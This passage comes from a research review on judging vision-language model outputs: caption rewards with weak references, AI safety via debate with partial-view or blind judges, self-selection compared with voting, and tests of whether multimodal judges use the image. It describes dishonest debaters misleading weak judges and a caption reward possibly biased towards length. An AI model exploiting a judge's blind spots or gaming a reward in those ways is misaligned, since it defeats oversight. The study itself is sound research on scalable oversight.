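| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 | 2.81 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 | 3.58 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 | 3.47 | 4.21 |

People ranked VCap's captions best on average. The captions were three times as long as Seed's but contained only slightly more confirmed errors, which is impressive if the count is complete.

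The comparison favours VCap in two ways, though. Its rivals' captions were compared with a 1,511-word caption, while VCap's were compared with captions of up to about 500 words, so the method exposed more of the rivals' omissions. And if the judge finds errors mainly where captions conflict, it will miss errors in details that only VCap mentions. The annotators also ignored remarks about mood and interpretation, so padding of that kind did not add to the error counts.

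The reward agreed with people on which of two captions was better in 61.1% of cases. The researchers compare this with 50% for guessing, but they count ties as agreement. The annotators had to rank captions without ties, so any ties came from the reward. If the reward gave both captions the same score in about 22% of cases and ranked the other pairs at random, agreement would also be 61.1%. The researchers don't report the number of ties.

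Random errors in the reward do little harm in training, but these errors may not be random. Among the five models, those with longer captions always had higher average rewards, and VCap's lead was larger under the reward than in people's judgments. Five models are too few to prove that the reward is biased towards length, and longer captions do tend to be more complete. But a model trained on a reward biased towards length would learn to write very long captions, as VCap did.

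### Weak references and weak judges

A small reference limits how many facts the judge tests, while an unreliable judge can get the results of those tests wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of true statements about which way people are walking, but 80% of false ones. A weak reference can leave such facts untested, but more checks by this judge make matters worse because its systematic bias can train the model to get them wrong.

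There is some evidence that a good judge can work with weak references. Ye, Zeng and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the judge in DCScore, DeCapBench's overall measure, and varied the reference captions. DCScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.66 with detailed human captions, 0.65 with captions by GPT-4o, 0.61 with captions by the much older InstructBLIP, and 0.55 with short COCO-style captions. Most of the agreement with human ratings remained even with the weakest references, although this result concerns evaluation and not training.

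Older references did harm in *BalCapRL*, possibly because of how the method uses them. A language model checks whether the new caption contains the reference's claims but never compares those claims with the image, so the model being trained can earn credit for repeating a hallucination. VCap's judge is supposed to discard such claims. The length of the older captions may also have contributed, through BalCapRL's length rule. The method worked with all three judges tested, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4.

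Judges differ widely in how well they spot errors, and the same judge can do much worse on captions from stronger models. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label about 104,000 sentences, most of them from captions by vision-language models, and had models score each one against its image. Qwen3-VL-235B separated true from false sentences with an AUROC of 0.82 for the weakest captioner, 0.66 for GPT-4o, 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.54, barely above chance, for Gemini 3 Pro. Better captioners make fewer and subtler errors, so a judge that stays frozen while the captioner improves could become less reliable during training, whatever the quality of the references.

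Models are even worse at judging their own captions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.81 to 0.87 on the captions of six other models and 0.54 on its own. Part of that drop occurs because Gemini's errors are hard to detect, since no other judge scored above 0.62 on them. But Saito and colleagues found the same tendency in several models, and GPT-4o gave its own false sentences higher scores than it gave Llama 4's.

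Even with a reference, Qwen3-VL-235B made many mistakes in VCap's human evaluation. Only 3,101 (44%) of the 7,099 errors it reported remained after filtering and review by annotators. Of the omissions it reported, 59% remained.

The choice of model to judge the captions during training would therefore matter a great deal, but VCap describes it only as a frozen multimodal model, without giving its name or size. Qwen3-VL-235B appears only in the human evaluation. The "weak-to-strong" in the paper's title refers to the references, which are weak. The term usually refers to a weak judge, and VCap's results can't show whether its judge was weak. If the judge was a much larger model, its knowledge could account for part of the improvement, whereas the result would be far more remarkable if the judge was another copy of Qwen3-VL-8B. A run with the untrained 8B model as both the reference writer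 and the judge would separate these possibilities, but VCap doesn't report one.

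## Debate before a judge who sees a few pixels or no image

In a debate, two players argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. In two experiments, researchers deliberately weakened the judge by hiding most or all of the image from it, while the players could see the whole image. The judge saw a few genuine pixels in the first experiment and had only the debaters' words in the second.

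### Revealing a digit one pixel at a time

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They tried it on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. If the image shows a 5, a game goes as follows:

1. Both players see the whole image. The honest player argues for 5, and the liar commits to a wrong digit, such as 6.
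2. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has four or six. They may pick any pixel that isn't black, but they can't change it.
3. The judge, a small neural network, computes a score for each digit from these pixels. The player whose digit scores higher wins.

The judge had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels and was not trained further during the games. A search program made the moves for both players, simulating 10,000 continuations per move and using the judge to score the outcomes. The experiment therefore tests strong play against this particular judge. No model learned from the verdicts.

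For each image, the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies, so it would almost never succeed if the judge chose at random. Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar didn't commit to a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess was wrong.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | First to move | Honest player wins, no commitment | Honest player wins, with commitment |
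|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Without commitment, the honest player's win rate is how often the judge's best guess is right, so it can be compared directly with the accuracy for random pixels. With six pixels, the win rate averages 74.4% over the two orders of play, 15 points higher than with random pixels, even though the dishonest player chose half of the pixels. Commitment raises it to 88.9%. Commitment helps more with four pixels, raising the win rate from 59.7% to 85.2%.

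Moving second also helps the honest player less if the liar must commit to a digit. With four pixels, the advantage is 17 points when the liar can keep changing its digit and 3 points when it can't.

### Why the honest player has an advantage

The rules guarantee that the pixels the players show are genuine, so the judge only has to check which of two digits they fit better. Irving and colleagues regard this guarantee as essential, because a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

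A blog post with the same title, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the intuition that an image probably contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to a lie. In its example, the liar traces the curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it look like a 6. The honest player answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. The liar has already committed to 6 and can't switch to another digit that fits those pixels too.

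Random pixels are a weak baseline, though, because nobody chose them to be informative. A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, added a control in which a single adviser picks both the answer and the evidence. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had learned only from random cells, the adviser could exploit it, and searching harder for convincing cells lowered the accuracy of the adviser's answers by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Debate avoided most of this loss, but it beat an average of the judge's scores over all 58,905 possible choices of four cells by at most 2.9 points.

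The researchers then used the correct labels to train judges on the evidence each method produces. On the digits, when the judge also saw which answer the adviser had proposed, the single adviser's answers were right 94.4% of the time, compared with 88.3% to 94.1% for the different forms of debate. An opponent seems to help mainly when the judge hasn't learned how the players choose evidence. Once it has, a single adviser works about as well, at least on simple images like these.

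Irving and colleagues also built a debate game for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and may tell the judge anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If one player lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal it and win, so a claim that goes unchallenged is probably true. In informal games, the honest player usually won. But a pixel can't settle every dispute. The players may agree that a spot is green but disagree about whether it is an eye or a blade of grass, and the judge then has to decide which interpretation fits the rest of the picture.

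### Two models argue before a judge that can't see

In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) gave the judge no image. Their debaters, which they call experts, were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

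The questions came from the benchmarks MME (yes/no questions about perception and reasoning), MMMU (college-level problems) and MathVista (mathematics with diagrams, charts and photographs). Two experts debated a question only if they had given different answers, so neither had to defend an answer it had not given. Each described the image and argued for two rounds. The judge read the question, both descriptions and the arguments, then chose an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it could choose an answer that neither expert had defended.

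For comparison, Adhikari and Lapata also ran consultancy, in which one expert argues for its answer and the judge questions that expert. The table gives accuracy on the questions where the expert disagreed with another expert.

| Expert | Expert alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
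| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The judge did better than each expert, but much of the gain over the weaker ones must come from their opponents. When Molmo-7B-O disagrees with a better model, adopting the other model's answer often helps. Comparing the judge with Qwen2.5-VL, the best expert, is a stricter test. Always siding with Qwen2.5-VL would give 55.0% in its debates, and the judge scored 5.5 points higher. Questioning Qwen2.5-VL without an opponent gave almost the same result as debate.

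Two experts that disagree can't both be right. Judging by the averages in the table, one of them was right in roughly 84% of debates, so picking a side at random would give about 42% accuracy. The judge's 59% accuracy is equivalent to picking the correct expert in about 70% of the debates that had one. This is clearly better than guessing, and it needs an explanation because the judge never compared any claim with the image.

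Some of the judge's information must come from the arguments. An expert that is wrong may contradict its own description or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The judge also learns more from two descriptions of the same image than from one.

The judge's own ability could explain another part. It is weaker than the experts only in that it can't see. It is over four times as large, and its training focused on reasoning, so it may solve a college-level problem itself once somebody has described the diagram. Adhikari and Lapata found that debate was especially valuable on MMMU, where all four experts did poorly. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) found that text-only models could answer some MMMU questions from the wording and the options. *MathVista* (2023) reported that text-only GPT-4 scored 29.2% on its benchmark, and that text-only models did better when they also received a caption and any text in the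 image.

The missing controls are a judge that reads only the question and a judge that reads the question and the two descriptions but not the debate. Without them, readers cannot tell how much the arguments contributed.

### Training on the judge's decisions

Adhikari and Lapata then used the verdicts as training data. The 32B model rewrote each judgment as an answer with an explanation, following instructions to write "as if you can see the image". They fine-tuned four models to produce these answers from the image and the question, without human labels. They then tested the models on a benchmark left out of the training data. The table combines the results for all three.

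| Model | Before | Trained on consultancy | Trained on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.0% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.4% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.1% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

All four models improved with debate, including two that took no part in the debates. The combined figures depend mostly on MME, which supplies 63% of the questions. LLaVA-OneVision rose from 74.6% to 85.4% on MME but only from 68.5% to 70.2% on MathVista, where Qwen2-VL fell from 56.7% to 53.0%.

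For LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, the consultancy answers produced about nine tenths of the gain, so these models may have benefited mainly from imitating a larger model's reasoning. The comparison is less exact because consultancy had about twice as many training examples. LLaVA-1.5 provides the best evidence for debate, since the consultancy answers made it worse.

This training is also riskier than RLAIF-V's because the models learn to reproduce visual details written by a model that never saw the image. For example, one training answer says that a blue umbrella is partly hidden by a black one "due to the angle and positioning". When Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to copy details it couldn't make out, it hallucinated more. Adhikari and Lapata tested only answers to questions, so they would not have detected a similar increase in hallucination when the models describe images.

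### Counts and absences

In both experiments, the hardest claims to settle are those that no single part of the image can prove. In the digit experiment, the lies that fooled the judge were mostly 8s and 9s, such as calling a 4 a 9. To refute a 9, the honest player would have to reveal a black pixel where the stroke closing the top of the loop should be, but the rules forbid revealing black pixels. Irving and colleagues suspect that this restriction explains the pattern.

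Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed such cases mathematically. In their model, the players take turns revealing true features of the world, and the judge updates its beliefs correctly. If each player has N turns and the answer depends on at most N features, the judge reaches the correct answer, because the honest player can reveal everything relevant. If the answer depends on one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

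Suppose an image has ten regions, and the judge gives each an independent 50% chance of containing a dog. An honest player who reveals five empty regions raises the probability of "there is no dog" only from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32. The liar can spend its turns revealing irrelevant details without ever showing a dog. It is even harder to establish whether the number of chairs is odd or even, because one hidden region can leave the judge at 50:50 even after it has seen all the others.

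Arguments can help here by letting the players narrow down the dispute before the judge looks at the image. Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting prime numbers that would also work for objects. Suppose there are 12 chairs and Alice claims 13. She has to state how many are in each half of the image, and the two numbers must add up to 13, so at least one of them is too high. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to divide it again. In an image with 64 regions, six divisions leave one region for the judge to check. The method also works for absent objects. If the image has no dog, the true count is zero, and a player who claims there is one eventually has to say which region it is in.

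This works only if Bob knows which half is wrong and the players have a rule for chairs that cross a boundary. The judge only has to add small numbers and inspect one region. A judge that sees no image can add the numbers but can't inspect the region, so it would be left with two models disagreeing about a single chair.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025 preprint) includes a real debate over whether an image contained fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One expert counted two grey cars and one minivan and concluded that two was less than one. Its description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky. The other expert also counted two grey cars, but explained that one was a tandem bicycle and the other was the minivan. The judge preferred the second expert, whose claims were more consistent with that expert's own description, and answered no. Both experts'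 counts lead to that answer, but the judge could not find out how many cars there were.

### When a blind judge is misled

The judge's instructions in the preprint are to rate each claim for relevance, common sense and detail, keep the claims with full marks, and check that they don't conflict with the same expert's description. A false claim can pass all these tests if it is plausible, detailed and consistent. Many hallucinations are plausible. For example, a judge that couldn't see the fruit shop would have no reason to doubt that there were apples on the left.

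A correct expert can also lose by arguing badly. In another example from the preprint, two experts argued about whether New Jersey or Georgia had the darker colour on a map. In the first round, one said Georgia and the other said New Jersey. In the second round, they swapped answers. A judge can't use consistency to decide who is right here, but could settle the question by looking at the map.

If both experts make the same mistake, they agree and there is no debate. Large differences between the experts are also a problem. Adhikari and Lapata report that judging worsened results for pairs such as Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME. Consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, is riskier still. Every expert except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right, whereas in debate the experts' win rates roughly matched their accuracy.

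Even a judge with all the evidence may fail to use it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker language models judged solutions to programming and logic problems that they could examine themselves. Adding a critic clearly improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a blind judge is always in a similar position with claims about an image, because it has to trust what the experts report seeing, though it can check the arithmetic in their arguments.

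Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. ScamCourt, a system for detecting scam videos described in *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), goes further by letting the judge see the video. One side argues that the video is a scam and the other that it isn't. A program verifies their citations, and the judge then checks their claims about what the video shows against the video before deciding.

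## Choosing among whole answers: where checking did not beat generating

In a debate, the judge picks one of two complete answers after reading arguments for both. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) gave vision-language models a similar choice without debaters. Each model answered a question several times and then picked one of its own answers. In most cases, taking the most common answer would have worked better.

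Five of the six models had gone through reinforcement learning to make them reason at length before answering. The sixth, Qwen2-VL-2B, had not. The questions were 754 geometry problems with diagrams from GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of getting from several responses to one answer:

- Majority voting: a program returns the most frequent final answer.
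- Self-selection: the model reads the question and all its responses, then names the best one.

With four responses per question, the percentages of correct answers on GeoQA were:

| Model | Single answer | Self-selection with image | Self-selection without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
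| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

Voting beat self-selection with the image for four of the six models. The gap was 19 points for VLAA-Thinker-3B, 8 for VLAA-Thinker-7B, and 2 or less for the other two. Where self-selection was ahead, its lead amounted to two or three questions. On MathVista, voting won for all five models tested:

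| Model | Self-selection with image | Self-selection without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 39.2 | 40.9 | 52.7 |
| R1-VL-7B | 59.3 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 50.3 | 52.1 | 66.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 75.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 |

With eight responses per question, voting won for all five models on both tests.

Removing the image made little difference to the judge on average, although Wu and colleagues write that the judge does better without it. On GeoQA with four responses, their claim holds for only two of the six models. Across both tests and both numbers of responses, removing the image helped in ten comparisons, hurt in ten and made no difference in one, and the average effect was less than 0.1 points.

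### A judge that did worse than a random pick

VLAA-Thinker-3B got 44.2% of the geometry problems right with a single answer and 27.5% when it chose among four answers. A random pick from the four should score about as well as a single answer, so failing to tell good answers from bad ones can't explain the drop. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's tendency to solve the problem again instead of choosing.

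The instructions probably made this worse. They require the judge to begin with "I choose response", a number and "because", so it has to give its verdict before any reasons, which is awkward for models trained to reason first. Part of the gap for the VLAA models may therefore be due to the prompt. But self-selection also lost clearly on MathVista with R1-VL-2B, which had handled the same prompt without trouble on GeoQA.

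The paper's title refers to moments when a model stops and writes that it has made a mistake. GPT-4o searched the responses for such moments. When the chosen answer was wrong, another response contained both such a moment and the right answer in only 3% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, so these moments could rarely have helped correct a wrong choice.

### Why a vote is hard to beat

Suppose a model gets a problem right 45% of the time. A vote among four responses, with ties broken at random, is right 68% of the time if the wrong answers are all different, but only 43% of the time if the model always gives the same wrong answer. Voting works well on geometry problems partly because there are many different wrong numbers a model can reach.

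Caption researchers usually have no such baseline, because no two long descriptions are the same. They compare a trained model with its untrained version, which writes one description. By that easier standard, self-selection on GeoQA helped three models and hurt three.

Voting is possible for single objects, though, and checking did better than voting there. Lee, Yoon and colleagues caught hallucinated objects more reliably by asking LLaVA-NeXT about each object than by counting how many of its captions mentioned it.

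Stronger models seem to gain more from picking the highest-scoring answer. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with voting on MathVista. Voting scored 4 to 7 points higher for three open models, but 1.4 points lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.3 points lower for GPT-4o mini. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 211 questions, so Gemini's difference is probably three questions.

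The two methods can also work together. *VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026) weights each vote by the model's confidence and by how much the model attended to the image. On MathVista and two other benchmarks, it beat the other selection methods tested.

### Checking a visible fact and checking a chain of reasoning

Suppose a model reads a radius of 2 from a diagram, assumes that two lines are perpendicular, applies a theorem and calculates a length. Checking whether the radius is labelled 2 is like checking whether an image contains an apple. But to judge the whole solution, the model also has to decide whether the theorem applies and whether the calculation is right, which may take as much work as solving the problem. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for finding the error in such a chain of steps, distinguishes errors of perception, knowledge, question comprehension and reasoning, and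 a check of visible facts catches only the errors of perception.

Wu and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the caption experiments. LLaVA-1.5 can mention a nonexistent apple in a caption, correctly answer that the image has no apple, and still choose poorly among four geometry solutions. But the results do refute the general claim that a model can check its visual answers better than it can produce them. Self-selection with the image did worse than voting in 19 of 21 comparisons, and both VLAA models solved more geometry problems by answering once than by answering four times and choosing one of the answers.

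Separating the visible facts from the rest of the chain can help a judge. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) have the solver state what each step takes from the image, while another model independently lists facts it reads from the image. If the two lists disagree, the program shrinks the judge's score for every step that relies on the image. With this addition, F1 scores for labelling steps as right or wrong rose by 0.7 to 6.9 points for all six general-purpose models tested as judges. These judges gave each step +1 or −1, and shrinking a score doesn't change its sign. The improvement must therefore have come from the list of facts, which the judges also received.

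But a narrow question helps only if its answer distinguishes between the candidate responses. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-30B answer medical image questions 16 times each and the larger Qwen3-VL-235B check either whole responses or single claims. They scored how well each kind of check distinguished right responses from wrong ones, with 0.5 meaning no information. Across four datasets, checks of whole responses scored 0.61 to 0.72, and ordinary checks of single claims scored 0.50 to 0.54. Their full method, which could use both kinds of check, beat voting by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

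This result is a counterexample to the idea that smaller questions are always better, but the claims were poorly suited to choosing among answers. On three of the datasets, they covered details such as the type of scan and the part of the body, which can easily be the same for a right and a wrong diagnosis. The answers were also short, so a whole response often contained little more than one claim that mattered.

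### Accepting an answer or trying again

A judge can also assess one answer at a time. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B answer questions about photographs, science and tables. An external judge from the InternVL3 family received the image, question and answer and replied yes or no. If it replied no, the model that had answered tried again. Both models did better on all three tests than when they answered only once. The judges ranged from 2B to 38B parameters, and larger ones generally helped more.

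Zhu and colleagues also had models check their own answers in this way. Averaged over five benchmarks, self-checking beat voting for all three models:

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Self-check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.5 | 57.2 | 59.4 |

This is the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that many of these questions are about something visible, such as an object or a table cell, and yes-or-no checks are most useful for such questions. Voting also added less than one point here, so it was easier to beat. The retry itself also helps, because its prompt includes the fact that a verifier rejected the first answer, which steers the model away from that answer.

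All 15 of the paper's scores for models trained with ordinary GRPO match those of the untrained models to two decimals, with no explanation. At least one set is probably mislabelled, so the smaller differences in the paper deserve some caution.

Across five wordings of the check, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the photograph questions ranged from 47.2%, when the prompt simply asked whether the answer was correct, to 52.4%, when it asked the model to look for the evidence the answer would require. Letting the model write its own checking questions was less reliable. On tables, accuracy fell from 53.7% with one such question to 51.4% with three, below the 52.8% the model reached without any check.

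### What a weak judge contributes

A strong judge may improve answers only because it could answer the questions better itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates this ability from skill at choosing among answers by testing each judge with and without the candidate answers. Qwen3.5-27B answered 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos eight times each. A randomly chosen answer was right 55.6% of the time, and the majority vote 58.9%.

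| Judge | Answering alone | Choosing among the eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% |

Phi-3.5, the weakest of these five judges, gained the most (19 points) from seeing the candidates, but it still did worse than a random pick among them. Its gain therefore came from Qwen's answers rather than its own judgment. On another video test, it also favoured options near the top of the list. Qwen gained more (29 points) when it judged its own answers, but only matched the vote.

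GPT-5.6 Sol is the most encouraging case. When it answered alone, it was slightly less accurate than a random Qwen answer, but when asked to choose among eight candidate answers, it was more accurate than the vote. Some of that lead came from answers that were not among the eight. Under stricter scoring that gives no credit for those answers, the lead is no longer statistically reliable.

Weak judges face a further problem when the model they supervise is already good. Suppose a model is right with probability p. The judge rejects a share a of its wrong answers and a share b of its right ones. After a rejection, a wrong answer becomes right with probability r, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability h. One round of checking changes accuracy by

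$$(1-p)\,a\,r - p\,b\,h$$

With r = 0.3 and h = 0.4, a judge that rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones raises accuracy by 6 points for a model that is right 60% of the time. The same judge lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for a model that is right 90% of the time, because there are few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. To break even on the stronger model, a judge would have to reject wrong answers at 12 times the rate it rejects right ones, compared with twice the rate for the weaker model. A judge that rejects 40% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones lowers even the weaker model's accuracy, by 2.4 points.

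A judge that accepts too many wrong answers can also make repeated checking useless. Jin and colleagues had six models check and correct their own answers about medical images over five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and on every dataset the models ended up accepting a wrong answer in at least two thirds of the cases they had initially got wrong. The researchers then replaced the general verdict with a question about the visible difference between two competing answers. Accuracy stayed about level, at 41.3%, so the narrower check prevented the loss but corrected few more answers than it spoiled.

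## Whether the judge perceives what the claim is about

Even a well-chosen question is no use if the judge can't make out the answer in the image. A judge can get a short, clear claim wrong in three ways:

| Failure | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't perceive the detail. | The price tag in the fruit shop says 8, but the digit is too small for the judge to tell it from a 3. | A sharper view of the tag |
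| The judge perceives the detail, but expectation outweighs it. | Somebody has painted the bananas blue, and the judge still accepts "the bananas are yellow". | Training, or an instruction to trust the image |
| The wording sways the judge. | Asked what is on the left, the judge doesn't mention apples, but it accepts "rows of glossy red apples fill the left side". | A neutral question, or a look at the image before reading the claim |

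The wrong verdict looks the same in all three cases, so researchers can only tell which failure occurred by varying the image or the text and seeing what changes.

### How far judges are behind people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,000 pairs of responses to measure how often a judge prefers the one that people considered better. The pairs cover generating and editing images, mixing text with images, and reasoning about images. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, agreed with people on 74% to 80% of the pairs, depending on the task, while people agreed with each other on more than 90%. GPT-5 averaged 72%, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 65%.

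The gap would be smaller on ordinary pairs, because for three of the four tasks Hu and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for nine judge models and pairs on which people disagreed. But the gap had hardly narrowed by August 2026. On image editing, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and 75.4% for a 9B judge trained for such comparisons.

Poor perception can't explain the whole gap, because part of it comes from the form of the answers. On the reasoning task, GPT-5 picked the better answer 88% of the time when only that answer contained an image, and 39% of the time when only the worse answer did.

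### Editing the image to see whether the verdict follows

One way to test whether a judge uses the image is to change the image and leave the text alone. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, examined this test with nine judges, in four steps:

1. They take a correct written solution to a question about an image and make one visual claim in it false. For example, the text now says that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, when it is red.
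2. They edit the image so that the false claim becomes true, here by making the tallest bar blue.
3. The judge assesses the same text with both images. If it relies on the image, its verdict should change.
4. They subtract the rate at which the verdict changes when they merely re-encode the image without altering its content.

The result is the Verdict Grounding Score, or edit score for short. It is 0 for a judge that ignores the image and 1 for a judge that always follows it.

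The other test uses only the original image. The judge scores the correct text and the text with the false claim, and the detection score is the share of cases in which the correct text scores higher. A judge that can't see the image should reach at most 0.5 if the false claim sounds as plausible as the true one.

A judge can do well at detection and badly on edits. Suppose it correctly reads the relevant detail in 80% of the original images but in only 40% of the edited ones, perhaps because the edit is hard to notice. Suppose also that its verdict changes in 5% of cases after re-encoding. Its detection score is 0.80 and its edit score is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Someone who saw only the edit score might conclude that the judge mostly ignores images and discard it. Khanbayov and Kurban call this wrong conclusion about the judge a false alarm. The term doesn't refer here to the judge rejecting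 a true claim.

Their theorem states when the edit score can't exceed the detection score. Let π₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the detail correctly, π₂ the share of edited images, and δ the rate of changed verdicts after re-encoding. Then

$$\text{detection} = \pi_1, \qquad \text{edit} = \pi_2 - \delta, \qquad \text{edit} \le \text{detection} \iff \pi_2 \le \pi_1 + \delta$$

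The condition holds whenever editing does not make the detail easier to read. The proof also assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the detail matches the claim, that the judge scores both texts on the same scale, and that a misreading of the original never matches the false claim. The last assumption fails when a detail has only two possible values, as in two of the four datasets.

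The theorem doesn't explain why a judge missed an edit. Khanbayov and Kurban cite research on both sides of the question of whether the judge perceived it. Among the studies they cite, one found models overlooking a change even with both images side by side, and another traced such failures to how models weigh the image against prior expectations.

### Llama's scores of 0.00 and 1.00

The edit score was at or below the detection score in 35 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset. These six combinations show how differently a low edit score can arise:

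| Judge | Dataset and number of images | Edit score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ScienceQA, 22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | MathVista, 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HallusionBench, 104 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ChartQA, 100 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | HallusionBench, 104 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | ChartQA, 100 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

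The ScienceQA images are maps with one US state highlighted, and the text names that state's capital. Llama-3.2-Vision scored the correct text higher on all 22 maps, yet its verdict never changed to match when the researchers highlighted a different state. Without the image, the five open judges had detection scores of 0.36 to 0.64 on this dataset. Even at 0.64, a judge would get all 22 right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so Llama must have used the maps.

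The 0.00 probably came from the fixed cut-off the researchers use to turn Llama's numerical score into a verdict, rather than from a missed edit. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 when they edited the maps, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off. The verdict didn't change even when they replaced the map with a blank image. The detection test has no cut-off because it compares two scores directly. A judge like this could still be useful for training with DPO or GRPO, which depend on differences between scores.

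On MathVista, Llama gave every text the same score under every condition, so its two zeros say nothing about what it perceives.

Khanbayov and Kurban count six false alarms, which are cases with an edit score below 0.20 and a detection score above 0.5. In four of them, the detection score was only 0.51 to 0.58, which a judge could reach by guessing. The other two, Llama on ScienceQA and Claude on HallusionBench, are convincing.

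They advise always reporting the detection score alongside the edit score. The detection score requires no additional images, and it describes the judge's performance on unedited images, the kind it will normally see in use. Removing the image is a less informative test. The four commercial judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank but in only 57% when it was the wrong image, so they were partly reacting to having no image at all.

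Neither score fully tests a judge, though. When choosing among several candidate texts on ChartQA, the judges picked one with a visual error in 11% to 71% of cases, and neither score reliably predicted which judges would do this most. The researchers also changed bars in the charts by different amounts, expecting verdicts to follow large changes more often than small ones. Three of four judges showed no such pattern and the fourth showed almost none, which counts against the idea that judges miss edits simply because the edits are small.

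### Misleading text beside the image

The wording of a claim can also affect a judge. On MathVista, three of the four open judges that Khanbayov and Kurban examined scored correct solutions about 7 to 9 out of 10 when the answer was "yes" but only 3 to 5 when it was "no".

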